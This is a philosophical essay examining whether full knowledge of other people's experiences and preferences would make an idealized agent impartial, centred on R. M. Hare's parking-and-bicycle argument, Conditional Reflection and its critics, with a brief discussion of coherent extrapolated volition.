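# Would fully knowing other people's experiences make an idealized agent impartial?

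## What would it mean to know another person's experience fully, and to be impartial?

Moral philosophers have long asked why anyone should care about other people. Some answer that a selfish person doesn't really know what others go through, and that if he did, their pains and wishes would matter to him, perhaps as much as his own. The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) gave this idea its most careful form in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He tried to show that anyone who fully knew other people's preferences, and was willing to make a moral judgment at all, would have to give those preferences the same weight as his own preferences of equal strength.

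Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, quotes and analyzes an example from Hare in which a driver wants to park but a stranger's bicycle is in the way. The driver could move it, but the cyclist would rather he didn't. Suppose the driver comes to know exactly how the cyclist would feel on finding the bicycle moved, including the irritation, the worry about scratches, and how long these feelings last. Does he now want something he did not want before, and if so, does he want it as much as the cyclist does? The answers depend on what "know" covers here and on what impartiality requires, which is much more than kindness.

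### Three senses of knowing an experience

The driver might know facts about the cyclist's experience that anyone could learn from a file, for example that the cyclist will be annoyed for ten minutes because a thief took his last bicycle, and that his pulse will jump when he sees the empty spot. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Emad Atiq allows that we may know truths about what pain feels like, the behaviour it tends to produce, and even its badness. He holds that knowing all of these truths still falls short of knowing another person's pain itself.

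Knowing what the experience is like requires more. The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something. Atiq is among those who think she gains acquaintance, a direct awareness of a thing that no belief about it can replace. The driver may not need to be annoyed at that moment to know what the cyclist's annoyance is like, because he can draw on memory and imagination. To represent an experience is to have in mind, in this way, what it is like for the person who has it.

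Hare asks the driver to imagine being in the cyclist's position with the cyclist's character and desires, or as Rabinowicz puts it, "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on". A driver who thinks of bicycles as junk learns very little by asking how he would feel, with his own character and desires, if somebody moved one.

Finally, the driver might undergo a copy of the experience, so that he feels the same annoyance himself. Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, distinguish two ways of sharing a pain. Two people might have a single pain between them, or they might have two pains of the same type, as two people can own the same model of shirt. Either kind of sharing can be full or partial. Many philosophers think that two people can't have a single pain, because a pain's identity depends partly on whose it is. The nearest thing to a real case is Krista and Tatiana, conjoined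 twins whose brains are connected by a band of neural tissue. Atiq cites a film in which Krista reports that her sister has a headache, and a moment later both girls howl. Everybody else can share at most a pain of the same type, and usually only a partial match. A fear feels different to people with different memories, so a perfect copy of the cyclist's annoyance might require copying much else about the cyclist.

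To know another person's experience by having a copy of it, you must also know what it is a copy of. If the driver woke up with an irritation exactly like the cyclist's but had never heard of the cyclist, he would know nothing about him. Atiq and Duncan therefore require that the person who "feels your pain" be aware of your pain as well as his own.

These kinds of knowledge differ in how closely they seem tied to motive. A swindler or a torturer may know very well what his victims feel and use that knowledge against them. A person who undergoes a copy of someone's suffering can hardly be unmoved, since suffering, as Atiq defines it, includes a felt aversion to the pain. But that aversion is primarily to one's own pain, so relieving that pain could satisfy it without helping the other person. The disputed case is representation, in which a person has another's distress vividly and accurately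 in mind without feeling it. It is unclear whether someone could do this and want nothing as a result.

Hare's theory concerns preferences, and a preference need not involve any experience. If the driver moves the bicycle and puts it back before the cyclist returns, the cyclist feels nothing, but the driver has still done something the cyclist did not want. Knowing the cyclist's experiences completely would not reveal this, so an idealized agent would also have to know what he wants and how much he wants it.

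### Altruism, benevolence and impartiality

An act is altruistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, when its motive is to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Helping the cyclist in order to look good does not count, because on the standard account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the desire for the other's well-being must be ultimate. Altruism does not require sacrifice. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that someone else can have it acts from pure altruism and loses nothing. Altruism does not require impartiality either, and the people we treat altruistically are often those we are attached to or grateful to. Benevolence, the disposition to want others to fare well, can be partial too.

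Impartiality here means giving equal weight to equally strong interests or preferences, whoever has them, oneself included. This is quite different from knowing another person's experience fully. Hare more or less took for granted that the strength of different people's preferences can be measured on one scale. Rabinowicz calls this highly contentious but grants it for the sake of argument. On that assumption, an egoist gives the cyclist's loss no weight. A partial altruist sincerely cares about it for the cyclist's sake, but gives it a tenth of the weight he gives an equal loss of his own. An impartial agent gives both losses the same weight.

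| Driver's gain | Cyclist's loss | Egoist | Altruist at one tenth | Impartial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | moves the bicycle | moves it (4 − 0.3 = 3.7) | moves it (4 − 3 = 1) |
| 4 | 6 | moves the bicycle | moves it (4 − 0.6 = 3.4) | leaves it (4 − 6 = −2) |
| 0.5 | 6 | moves the bicycle | leaves it (0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1) | leaves it (0.5 − 6 = −5.5) |

In the last row the altruist gives up something he wants for a stranger's benefit, which is altruism on any definition. In the middle row he imposes a loss of 6 to secure a gain of 4. He fully knows the cyclist's feelings but discounts them, so more information about them would not change his choice.

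Discounting strangers' interests matters less as the number of strangers affected grows. If moving an obstacle would gain the driver 4 and make each of eleven strangers lose 4, an altruistic driver who gives strangers' interests one tenth the weight of their own would leave it in place (4 − 4.4 = −0.4). An impartial driver would leave it in place even if only two strangers were affected. So a modest altruist can agree with an impartial agent about large public questions and still disagree when one person's interests conflict with another's.

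Impartiality does not guarantee benevolence. Under Bernard Gert's formal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts as a starting point, a person is impartial in some respect toward a group if his actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. An agent who gave no weight to anyone's interests, including his own, would meet this definition, as would one who wished everyone equal harm. An argument from knowledge to impartial benevolence must therefore establish both that the agent would give other people's interests some positive weight and that he would give them the same weight as his own.

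Under Gert's definition, we also have to say which group someone is impartial toward. A mother of five who sits on a hiring committee may be impartial among her children and among the candidates, yet prefer her own children to everyone else's. A judge is impartial about a quarrel in which he has no stake. The driver's case is harder because he does have a stake. On the utilitarian understanding, a strictly impartial agent must not even take a pleasure for herself when she could give an enemy a slightly larger one.

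Giving everyone's interests equal weight can still mean treating people very unequally. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire threatened both Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, someone who could save only one of them should choose the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were that person's mother. Godwin's reason was that the archbishop's writings would benefit thousands, not that the archbishop's own interests counted for more.

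A person can judge that everyone matters equally without being moved equally by everyone. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view ... of the Universe". Thomas Nagel agrees, and agrees that we can occupy that point of view in imagination, but he asks whether it should dominate our practical reasoning when each of us also has a life of his own to live. Someone might accept Sidgwick's judgment as true and still give a stranger's good a tenth of the weight they give their own.

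### Idealized agents and the practical question

An idealized agent is an imagined version of a person with better knowledge or reasoning, and philosophers use it to define what the person really wants or ought to want. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach that he believes is water, what he really wants is presumably what he would want if he knew what was in the glass. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea from Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton, who in 1986 required the improved self to be "fully and vividly informed". Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" similarly says that, in such theories, the ideal self must understand her situation imaginatively as well as intellectually. Hare's version, which he calls the archangel,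 has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses.

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after such improvements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He described this as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to our own idea of a good person, and had matured longer together. The first condition gives practical importance to an old question in moral philosophy, whether people who knew enough about each other would become impartial. If they would, the AI would be impartial without anyone having to program it to be. If they would not, they would still give some people's interests less weight than others', and any impartiality would have to come from the other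 conditions or from the rule for combining their wishes.

Much then depends on what kind of knowledge "knew more" includes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this plain fact, he would ask for box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, changes the condition to knowing everything the AI knew, and uses "increased knowledge" to mean true knowledge of declarative facts and expected outcomes. Neither formulation obviously requires anyone to know what another person's life is like from the inside.

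Yudkowsky has also resisted one way of adding it. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he considers a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks taking it is a very good idea. He does not want that craving to count, in his extrapolated volition, as a reason to give him the drug. He therefore prefers a procedure in which his present values judge his possible future experiences to one with "direct empathy", in which the future self's impulses turn into equally strong wants. He was thinking mainly of his own future selves, but Hare's argument needs something very close to direct empathy with other people.

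### From knowing to weighing equally

The argument from knowledge to impartiality has three steps. They are easy to conflate, but someone can accept one without accepting the next.

Step A goes from knowing what another person wants to having a preference about being in that person's place. Suppose the cyclist wants the bicycle left alone with a strength of 6, and the driver wants to park with a strength of 4. The driver knows that if he were the cyclist, with the cyclist's desires, he would want the bicycle left alone with a strength of 6. That preference is hypothetical, since he would have it only if he were the cyclist. According to step A, if he fully knows this, he must now prefer, with a strength of 6, that the bicycle stay where it is if he is ever in the cyclist's place. This second preference is conditional, which means he already has it, but it is about a situation he is not in.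 Rabinowicz, following Allan Gibbard, calls the principle Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it was a conceptual truth and held that nobody can know "the extent and quality of others' suffering" without acquiring such a preference.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes imagining being Napoleon, which is imagining what it was like to be him, from imagining that I am Napoleon, which supposes a possible situation with me in it. The first may be enough to make a person ambivalent about Waterloo. Hare's argument requires the driver to do the second, which is slightly odd, because the preference in step A is about what happens to me.

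An egoist can therefore readily accept step A. People who insure their houses have firm preferences about fires they never expect to see, and those preferences don't make them altruists.

Step B applies the driver's conditional preference to the actual cyclist. The driver can reply that he is not the cyclist and that, as Rabinowicz observes, the probability that he will ever occupy exactly the cyclist's position is zero. Moving the bicycle today therefore does not frustrate his preference about what should happen if he were the cyclist. Hare defends the step by appealing to universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment about one situation apply to every situation with the same general features, whoever occupies which role. If the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he must make the same judgment about the imagined case in which he is the cyclist who minds. This argument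 applies only to people who make moral judgments, and Hare conceded that anyone may decline to make them.

Step C gives all the preferences acquired this way equal weight. The driver now has a 4 on one side and a 6 on the other, so he has to act on the 6. If more people are involved, he has to add up all their preferences without discounting those that come from positions that are not really his. An agent who took steps A and B but then counted every preference acquired from someone else at one tenth would be the partial altruist in the table.

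Knowledge mainly helps with step A. Steps B and C might follow from rationality or, as Hare believed, from the logic of moral words. Or they might need a moral premise that no amount of information about other minds can provide.

Some philosophers argue that imagined role reversals are unnecessary because feeling another's pain already involves being moved by it. Atiq argues that a person directly aware of another's pain, and of the other's aversion to it, would necessarily be averse to that very pain. This aversion would be directed from the start at something happening to an actual person, so step B would be unnecessary.

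The argument needs the strongest kind of sharing, in which two people have the very same pain, and Atiq thinks it unlikely that anyone has ever known another's suffering in this way. Ordinary empathic distress only simulates such sharing, and a person can relieve that distress by looking away. Sharing pain also has little bearing on the cyclist's case, since his preference may involve no suffering. And by Atiq's own account, even someone who shared another's pain would be bound to act on it only to the extent that his aversion to the pain outweighed his other desires. So the question of weight, which is step C, arises again.

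## How does Hare argue from knowledge to impartiality?

In Hare's own version of the parking case, the driver badly wants the space and the cyclist only mildly dislikes having his bicycle moved. Hare concludes that the driver ought to move it. So the impartiality he argues for means acting on the stronger wish, whether it is the driver's own or the cyclist's.

Hare (1981) splits the argument between two chapters, "Another's Sorrow", on knowing what other people go through, and "Universalization", on moral judgment. Commentators have reconstructed it in several ways. Hare wrote that Allan Gibbard, unlike many writers, "gets me right", and Daskal (2019) quotes this remark in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* to support his own reconstruction. The version below separately states the principle that Gibbard named.

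1. Moral judgments are prescriptions. Anyone who sincerely judges that the driver ought to move the bicycle wants him to move it.
2. Moral judgments are universalizable, so anyone who makes that judgment must also make it about the case in which he himself is the cyclist.
3. A rational judgment takes account of the facts, and these include what everyone affected prefers and how strongly.
4. By Conditional Reflection, anyone who fully knows the cyclist's preference acquires an equally strong one about being in the cyclist's place.
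5. So a driver who fully knows the cyclist's preference has two preferences of his own that bear on his judgment. A conflict between two people has become a conflict within one.
6. People settle conflicts among their own preferences by strength.
7. So a driver who knows the facts and makes a moral judgment will give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

Hare thought the same reasoning works for any number of people, and that anyone who follows it will reach the conclusions of preference utilitarianism. On this view, the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

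### What a moral judgment commits the driver to

For Hare, a prescription is close to a command. "The driver ought to move the bicycle" entails "Let the driver move the bicycle", and nobody can sincerely accept that command without wanting the driver to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone's first objection is that people often don't do what they judge they ought to do. Hare replied that such people either cannot bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, whom Daskal cites, knew of nobody else who connected moral judgment to motive so closely. If the connection is weaker than Hare believed, his argument might still give the driver an impartial opinion about what he ought to do, but the driver could hold that opinion and want something else.

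Universalizability excludes judgments that depend on who is in which position, but it allows very specific ones. The driver may propose that people in red cars who are late for the dentist ought to move bicycles. That principle names nobody, so it is universal in Hare's sense. But it doesn't help the driver, because when he imagines the roles reversed, the other man has the red car and the appointment, and the driver has the bicycle.

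The same requirement explains why "in his place" has to include the cyclist's character and desires. One general feature of the actual situation is that the bicycle's owner minds. If the driver imagined owning the bicycle while keeping his own indifference to bicycles, the owner in his imagined case wouldn't mind, so his judgment about the actual case wouldn't commit him to any judgment about the imagined one. He has to hold everything fixed except which of the two people he is.

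C. C. W. Taylor objected in 1965 that Smith cannot imagine being Napoleon, because nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993), Hare answered by distinguishing names from the word "I". When we call someone "Smith", we ascribe properties to him that may be incompatible with Napoleon's, but the word "I" ascribes no such properties. For example, everyone would understand a notice on a stove that read "I am hot". So Smith can think "if I were Napoleon" without contradicting himself, even if the phrase "if Smith were Napoleon" makes no sense.

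This reply may show only that the sentence is grammatical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zeno Vendler accepted that "I" might work roughly as Hare says, but denied that this implies a bare subject that could occupy any role. Hare did not want to believe in such a subject either, but he continued to speak of a world in which he was Napoleon as a different world from ours.

### The bicycle case, with numbers

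Suppose that the driver wants the space with strength 4 and that the cyclist's aversion has strength 1. The driver learns about the aversion in the usual ways, from what the cyclist says and by analogy with himself. He then uses imagination to make what he has learned vivid to himself. Hare does not treat imagination as a source of information about other people, and he calls it a common source of error. By Conditional Reflection, the driver then also has a preference of strength 1 that nobody move the bicycle if he is ever in the cyclist's position.

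As Rabinowicz reads Hare, the driver now tests judgments to find one he can accept for both situations. He starts with "let the driver move the bicycle" and extends it to the case with the roles reversed, where he has an opposing preference of strength 1. He can still prescribe it, because his preference for moving the bicycle in the actual case has strength 4. If he tries "let the driver leave the bicycle alone", he has to reject it, because the preference of 4 now opposes the judgment and is the stronger one. If the cyclist's aversion had been 6, he would have rejected the first judgment and accepted the second.

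Hare compares this with a case in which the driver owns the bicycle. Moving it is a moderate nuisance and being unable to park is a great one, so he moves it, and he needs no moral principle to decide this. Hare sees no reason to treat the stranger's bicycle differently once the driver has taken on the stranger's preference. Critics reply that the owner's preferences are both about what to do now, whereas the driver's acquired preference is about an imaginary case, so it may not conflict at all with his wish to park (the No-Conflict Problem).

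If the argument works, the cyclist must reach the same verdict as the driver. He too can learn how much the driver wants the space, acquire a preference of 4 about being in the driver's position, and conclude that the driver ought to move the bicycle. In general, two people who make moral judgments and know the same facts can disagree only if one of them has made a logical mistake. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 1982, found this consequence implausible because it means that no disagreement is "moral all the way down".

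### Why Hare says that "I" is partly prescriptive

From his first book onwards, Hare held that no set of facts entails a prescription. Conditional Reflection seems to break this rule, because it takes the driver from a fact about what he would want to something he does want. Hare avoided this conflict by denying that the thought "I would want the bicycle left alone" is purely factual.

When the driver thinks of some person as himself, he may partly be describing that person, for instance as having a certain brain or certain memories, but Hare holds that he is also expressing concern for what the person wants. In Hare's example of a dental appointment, thinking of the person about to sit in the dentist's chair as me includes wanting that person not to suffer. If I believed that the patient would suffer and sincerely said that I had no objection, I would not really be thinking of the patient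 as myself. Hare extends this to imaginary cases, so when the driver supposes that he is the cyclist, he is concerned, within the supposition, for what the cyclist wants. Hare can therefore say that the driver's new preference comes from the meaning of "I" and not from the facts alone.

Hare prepares for this with a related claim about suffering, which Coetzee (1992) sets out in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*. A person who is suffering knows that he is, and has a motive for ending it. Someone who said he was suffering but didn't mind would be contradicting himself. Hare does not say this about pain, which people can feel without minding if it is slight or if they have had a lobotomy. From the claim about suffering, he infers that I don't really know what your suffering is like unless I am now equally averse to suffering like that myself in your position. The aversion is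 to my own suffering in that position, not to yours. Philosophers dispute whether "I" means what Hare says it means, and whether we endorse everything we would want in another person's place.

Hare himself says that calling someone "I" expresses considerably more concern for him than for people one does not call "I". So the driver gets his new preference from self-concern, by thinking of the cyclist's position as possibly his own. An egoist can therefore have that preference too.

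### Now for now, now for later, later for later

Hare modelled the driver's reasoning on the way a sensible person treats his own future. He sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. Suppose a man of twenty is thinking of getting a tattoo. He wants it on his arm today, which is a preference he has now for now, and he wants it to be there when he is fifty, which is a preference he has now for later. But suppose he also knows that at fifty he will want it gone. Hare called that later preference "then-for-then", because the man will have it at fifty and it will be about his life at fifty.

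Prudence, as Hare defines it, requires the man to have an overriding desire now to satisfy his now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. His pleasure in the tattoo today and his dislike of it at fifty both count, but his present opinion about how his arm should look at fifty does not count in itself. If he vividly represents the later dislike, Conditional Reflection implies that he has a present preference to match it, which he can weigh against his wish for the tattoo today. Coetzee adds that Hare thought it rational for the man to discount the later dislike because he can't be sure of it, but irrational to discount it merely because it is thirty years away.

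The driver treats the cyclist's preference as the prudent man treats his own later preference. He represents it, acquires a matching preference and does not discount it for distance. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "universalized prudence". But prudence gives the man with the tattoo a reason to look after his later self because he will one day be fifty. The driver will never be the cyclist, so prudence gives him no comparable reason to look after the cyclist, and only universalizability can take its place.

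The classification also affects which of other people's preferences the driver should count. As a simplifying assumption, Hare considers only those that people would keep if they were perfectly prudent. Coetzee illustrates this with a dental patient who wants the drilling to stop. A dentist who fully knows this must want the drilling to stop if he is ever in the patient's position. But he may want more strongly that his own dentist continue and spare him months of toothache. A prudent patient would agree, so the dentist can keep drilling with a clear conscience, even though he fully knows the patient wants him to stop.

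The assumption has awkward results in other cases. The pharaoh Cheops wanted a big funeral, but he would not be alive to want it when it took place. He had only a present wish about the future, so prudence as Hare defines it gives that wish no weight, and the people burying him could apparently ignore it. Hare believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences, including ones like this, but he left the matter unfinished. An idealized agent who followed the simplified theory would be impartial between a narrower range of wishes than one who followed the full account.

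### How the fanatic lost his place

Hare had used a simpler argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Suppose Ann owes Ben money, Ben owes Carl money, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. Ben can say "I will put Ann in prison" without committing himself to anything further. If he says "I ought to put Ann in prison", he commits himself to the view that Carl ought to put him in prison, which he is unlikely to want. The argument applies even if Ben owes nobody anything, since his judgment also covers the imaginary case in which he is in Ann's position.

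The argument fails if Ben believes so firmly that debtors deserve a hard time that he would sincerely accept prison for himself. Hare called people like this fanatics. His worst example was a Nazi who was willing to be persecuted himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Such a person had made no mistake about the facts or logic, and in 1963 Hare conceded that it would be impossible to argue with someone whose desires were eccentric enough. He could therefore claim only that nearly all moral disagreements rest on mistakes.

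Hare's 1963 argument asked what the fanatic, with his present ideals, would accept for himself, so the fanatic could imagine himself as a victim and still approve of the persecution. Over the next two decades, Hare came to treat an ideal as one more preference, with a strength like any other. On this view, a person who lets his own ideals override other people's stronger desires shows a kind of egoism. In 1981 Hare added a principle called Conditional Reflection, which Rønnow-Rasmussen does not find in the 1976 version of the argument. Under this principle, a Nazi who fully knows what his victims go through must acquire, for each victim's position, a preference against the persecution as strong as that victim's own. If his ideal has a strength of 50 and ten victims each want to escape with a strength of 20, his acquired preferences total 200 and outweigh his ideal.

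A fanatic whose preference for his ideal outweighed all the opposing preferences would still get his way, but a preference utilitarian would have to agree with him. Hare relied on such cases being rare in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it possible but improbable that a creditor would rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently.

Before this change, Hare had hoped to derive everything from the logic of moral words and ordinary facts about what people want. Coetzee points out that the new principle is a claim about knowledge and does not depend on universalizability. Hare's case against the fanatic now rests on his claims about "know" and "I", and a critic can reject those claims while accepting everything he says about "ought".

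### What knowledge does without moral judgment

If Hare is right about "know" and "I", Conditional Reflection applies to everyone, including people who never use a moral word. But it gives them preferences only about imagined cases. In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon makes this clear by describing a separate step, based on universalizability, that turns the driver's concern about the imagined case into a preference about the actual bicycle. A driver who only asks himself "What shall I do?" never takes that step.

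Hare therefore claims only that full knowledge makes a person impartial if he also decides to judge morally. This works only if judging morally means judging by Hare's method, and Nagel thinks Hare is wrong to assume that it does. Nagel imagines a libertarian who objects to paying taxes to support destitute mothers. This man sincerely holds that if he were such a mother, it would still be wrong to tax others to feed him. He is judging universally, and most people would say he is judging morally. But he does not add up preferences, because he thinks property rights matter more. According to Nagel, Hare can accuse him of misusing the word "ought" only by building into its meaning the moral intuition that nobody should prefer his own lesser good to another's greater good. If Nagel is right, even a fully informed person who sincerely makes moral judgments could remain partial.

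Hare himself accepts that an amoralist can escape the requirements of moral judgments by declining to make them. He can avoid words like "ought" or, as Lebon notes, use them only to say that nothing is morally required. An amoralist driver whose wish for the space has a strength of 4 may know that the cyclist's aversion has a strength of 6 and still park, without making a mistake in logic or overlooking any fact.

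Hare tries to persuade the amoralist on grounds of self-interest, since a moral reason would assume what the amoralist rejects. He admits that a moral act can leave the person who does it worse off, but he argues that people have to rely on settled dispositions, because they can't work out their own advantage afresh on every occasion and would often get it wrong if they tried. Hare asks what dispositions we would give a child if we cared only about that child's good, and he thinks we would choose moral ones. He says that crime doesn't benefit the criminal, and that people who do not love their fellows are less successful at living happily among them. He adds that it is hard for a person to train himself to behave well only when it will earn him approval.

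Lebon agrees that we would bring up such a child to obey the law and be loyal to friends, but doubts that we would go much further. Much selfishness is legal, and some illegal conduct, such as understating self-employment income, carries little risk or disgrace. A child raised purely for his own good would probably be kind to his own circle but not risk his life for a stranger. Lebon grants that these are unverified opinions about matters of fact, but Hare offers little evidence on the other side.

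Even if Hare is right about the child, the morality that serves a person's own interests may not be very impartial. Hare thinks that people should mostly live by simple rules, such as not lying, and should weigh everyone's preferences only when choosing the rules or when the rules conflict. He also fits the rules to what ordinary people can manage, and says that if he were as saintly as Mother Teresa, he might have much more demanding rules. Nagel replies in the London Review of Books that this lets natural partiality override the demands of impartiality. An amoralist who took Hare's advice could adopt the ordinary rules and still favour himself and his family wherever those rules allow it.

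The advice also depends on human limitations. Hare concedes that an all-knowing and all-powerful "arch-demon" would act morally when that served its interests and selfishly otherwise, because it could calculate each case correctly. The more an agent knows, the less it needs fixed moral habits to protect its own interests. An idealized agent with complete knowledge of everyone's preferences would have almost none of the self-interested reasons that Hare gives ordinary people for making moral judgments.

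## Does knowing what I would want in your place make me want it now?

Hare thinks even an amoralist cannot fully know what the cyclist wants without coming to want something himself. This is step A, which is supposed to need only knowledge.

In a 1988 essay on Hare, Allan Gibbard called the principle behind this step Conditional Reflection. As Rabinowicz states it, a person who fully knows what he would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case, with the same direction and strength. Hare held that the driver cannot know that he would have a preference in the hypothetical case, and what having it would be like, unless he already has a matching preference about that case.

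Predicting that I would want something in a situation is different from wanting it now for that situation, though the two sound so alike that the step from one to the other can look trivial. Rønnow-Rasmussen is convinced that if his family were in danger he would want them saved before himself, but he admits that when the time came he might care more about saving himself. Even if he became certain that he would put himself first, he could still want now, without contradiction, that his family get out first in that emergency. Conditional Reflection is therefore a substantive claim about how knowledge affects what people want.

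The claim is most convincing about tastes. In another of Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, a man who dislikes opera imagines himself in the position of someone who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. According to Hare, the man must now want *Rigoletto* to be played if he is ever in that person's place. Most people would readily agree that if they loved opera, they should get to hear some.

### Sadists and smokers

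Other preferences do not carry over so easily. A gentle woman knows that if she were a sadist, she would want to cause pain. Rabinowicz points out that knowing this does not make a person now want to cause pain, even for the imagined case where she is a sadist. The woman thinks the preference is corrupt, and she may hope that somebody would stop her if she became a sadist.

Addiction is a more ordinary counterexample. Rønnow-Rasmussen, a smoker, says that when he finishes a cigarette he no longer wants one, but he knows he will in an hour. He now wants to have the willpower to resist when that happens. Hare cannot easily reply that Rønnow-Rasmussen doesn't really know what the craving will be like, since he has had it many times. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of the craving he would have as a heroin addict.

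Hare could reply that these people do acquire the matching preferences but that stronger ones outweigh them. The gentle woman would then have some preference for hurting people if she were a sadist, but the preferences she acquired from the victims' positions would outweigh it. But an outweighed preference usually leaves some regret. A dentist who keeps drilling still regrets the patient's discomfort. Suppose the sadist's victims are actors who only pretend to be in pain, and he never finds out. If the woman had acquired his preference, she should regret that the pain is fake. Few people would, which suggests that she never acquired the preference at all.

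The smoker's case is also a problem for Hare's account of prudence, which gives priority to the later wish. Ingmar Persson objected in 1983 that the later wish may come from a poorer grasp of the situation. If the smoker can think about his lungs now but in an hour will think only about the cigarette, deferring to his later self seems imprudent.

### Does the word "I" settle it?

Hare's main defence is that "I" is partly prescriptive, so that thinking of someone as myself already involves siding with what that person wants. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that this conflicts with Hare's own account of prescribing as telling someone to make something the case. Hare had agreed with the philosopher John Searle that a speaker who uses a prescriptive word in an "if" clause is not prescribing. Someone who says "If I ought to pay my taxes, I will pay them" has not told anybody to pay. The driver's thought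 also begins with "if", so by Hare's account the driver can suppose that he is the cyclist without prescribing anything.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, following Persson, asks why we could not remove the prescriptive element from "I", even if it has one. Hare himself had argued that people can take a word that mixes description with approval and use it only to describe. The driver could do the same with "I", and then imagine the cyclist's whole position without siding with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about how logic, as opposed to human nature, could restrict my attitude towards my being Napoleon if that were a possible situation like any other.

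### Pain that does not bother the patient

Hare's other defence relies on his view that nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to end. He had distinguished suffering from pain in his half of Hare and Gardiner's two-part symposium *Pain and Evil* (1964). He argues there that "pain" sometimes means a bare sensation and sometimes that sensation together with dislike of it. "Suffering" always implies dislike, but people can suffer from things other than pain, such as tickling or stifling.

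Hare compares pain with cold. A man who keeps diving into cold water may stop minding it, even though it feels just as cold as before. Similarly, we could understand a man who said that lying on a bed of nails was intensely painful but caused him no suffering, though we might not believe him. Hare also cites experiments in which C. A. Keele and R. Smith put chemicals on the raw base of a blister and asked people to rate the sensation from "no pain" to "very severe". People tended to call only the unpleasant sensations "pain", and described weaker ones as stinging or pricking. Keele still thought that the same sensation was present across the whole range, with unpleasantness added at the upper end.

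In more dramatic cases from medicine, some lobotomy patients report pain that they do not mind. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities lists Hare's paper among the earliest in ethics to mention cases in which pain or its unpleasantness occurs without the other. In 1999 M. Ploner and two colleagues reported the reverse of the lobotomy cases, a patient with a brain lesion who felt the unpleasantness without the sensation. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret such reports.

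If the lobotomy patients are right that they feel pain without minding it, knowing what someone's pain feels like is not enough to give an onlooker a motive. Suppose the driver knows that a patient has severe leg pain and does not mind it. The driver may shudder at the thought of being in the patient's place, but only because he imagines disliking the pain as he himself would. If he imagines it with the patient's indifference, he finds no aversion to match.

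Hare counts a state as suffering only if the person in it wants it to end, so by his definition these patients are not suffering, and no patient could refute his claim about suffering. But the definition covers only the sufferer's own wish. Hare still has to show that an onlooker who knows about the suffering must also want it to end in the hypothetical case where the onlooker is the sufferer. To show this, he must assume that nobody can represent an aversion without acquiring a matching one, which is Conditional Reflection again.

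It is also unclear whether the sufferer's dislike is what makes pain bad. Some philosophers infer that it is, because pain does not seem bad when nobody minds it. In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) argues that this inference fails and that pain may be bad because of how it feels. If so, an onlooker who learned how pain feels might come to care about it, but he would be responding to the feeling itself rather than copying the sufferer's preference.

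### Betting on what one would believe

Rabinowicz suggests that Conditional Reflection may be a requirement of rationality instead of a conceptual truth. It would then apply to people who are "ideally self-integrated and self-confident". A person could then know what he would want in some case without wanting it now, but he would be irrational.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar principle for beliefs in 1984. If you know how confident you would be of something in some situation, you should already be that confident of it on the supposition that the situation arises. He argued that anyone who violates this principle will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

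Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that she will talk to her brother tonight. She knows that if she does, she will come away 80% confident that a certain horse will win. But she now thinks that even if they talk, the horse has only a 50% chance. A bookmaker who knows all this can offer her three trades:

- She sells him a ticket for £5 that pays £10 if the horse wins. They cancel the sale if she does not talk to her brother.
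- She pays him £1 for a ticket that pays £2 if she talks to her brother.
- If she does talk to him, she buys back the horse ticket for £8, which by then seems to her a fair price.

Ann thinks each trade is fair when she makes it, but she loses money to the bookmaker whether or not she talks to her brother. If she does, she loses £3 on the horse ticket and makes £1 on the other, a net loss of £2. If she doesn't, she loses £1.

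In 1989 Rabinowicz suggested that a similar argument might work for preferences. For example, a smoker might pay a friend £5 today to keep his cigarettes from him tomorrow, then pay another £5 tomorrow to get them back, spending £10 to end up where he started.

But the argument works only if there is some chance that the situation will arise. If Ann were certain that she would not talk to her brother, she would pay nothing for the £2 ticket, the sale of the horse ticket would not go through, and the bookmaker could not make money. The driver likewise has no chance of ever being the cyclist, so Rabinowicz concludes that the betting argument does not seem to apply to the role reversals Hare needs.

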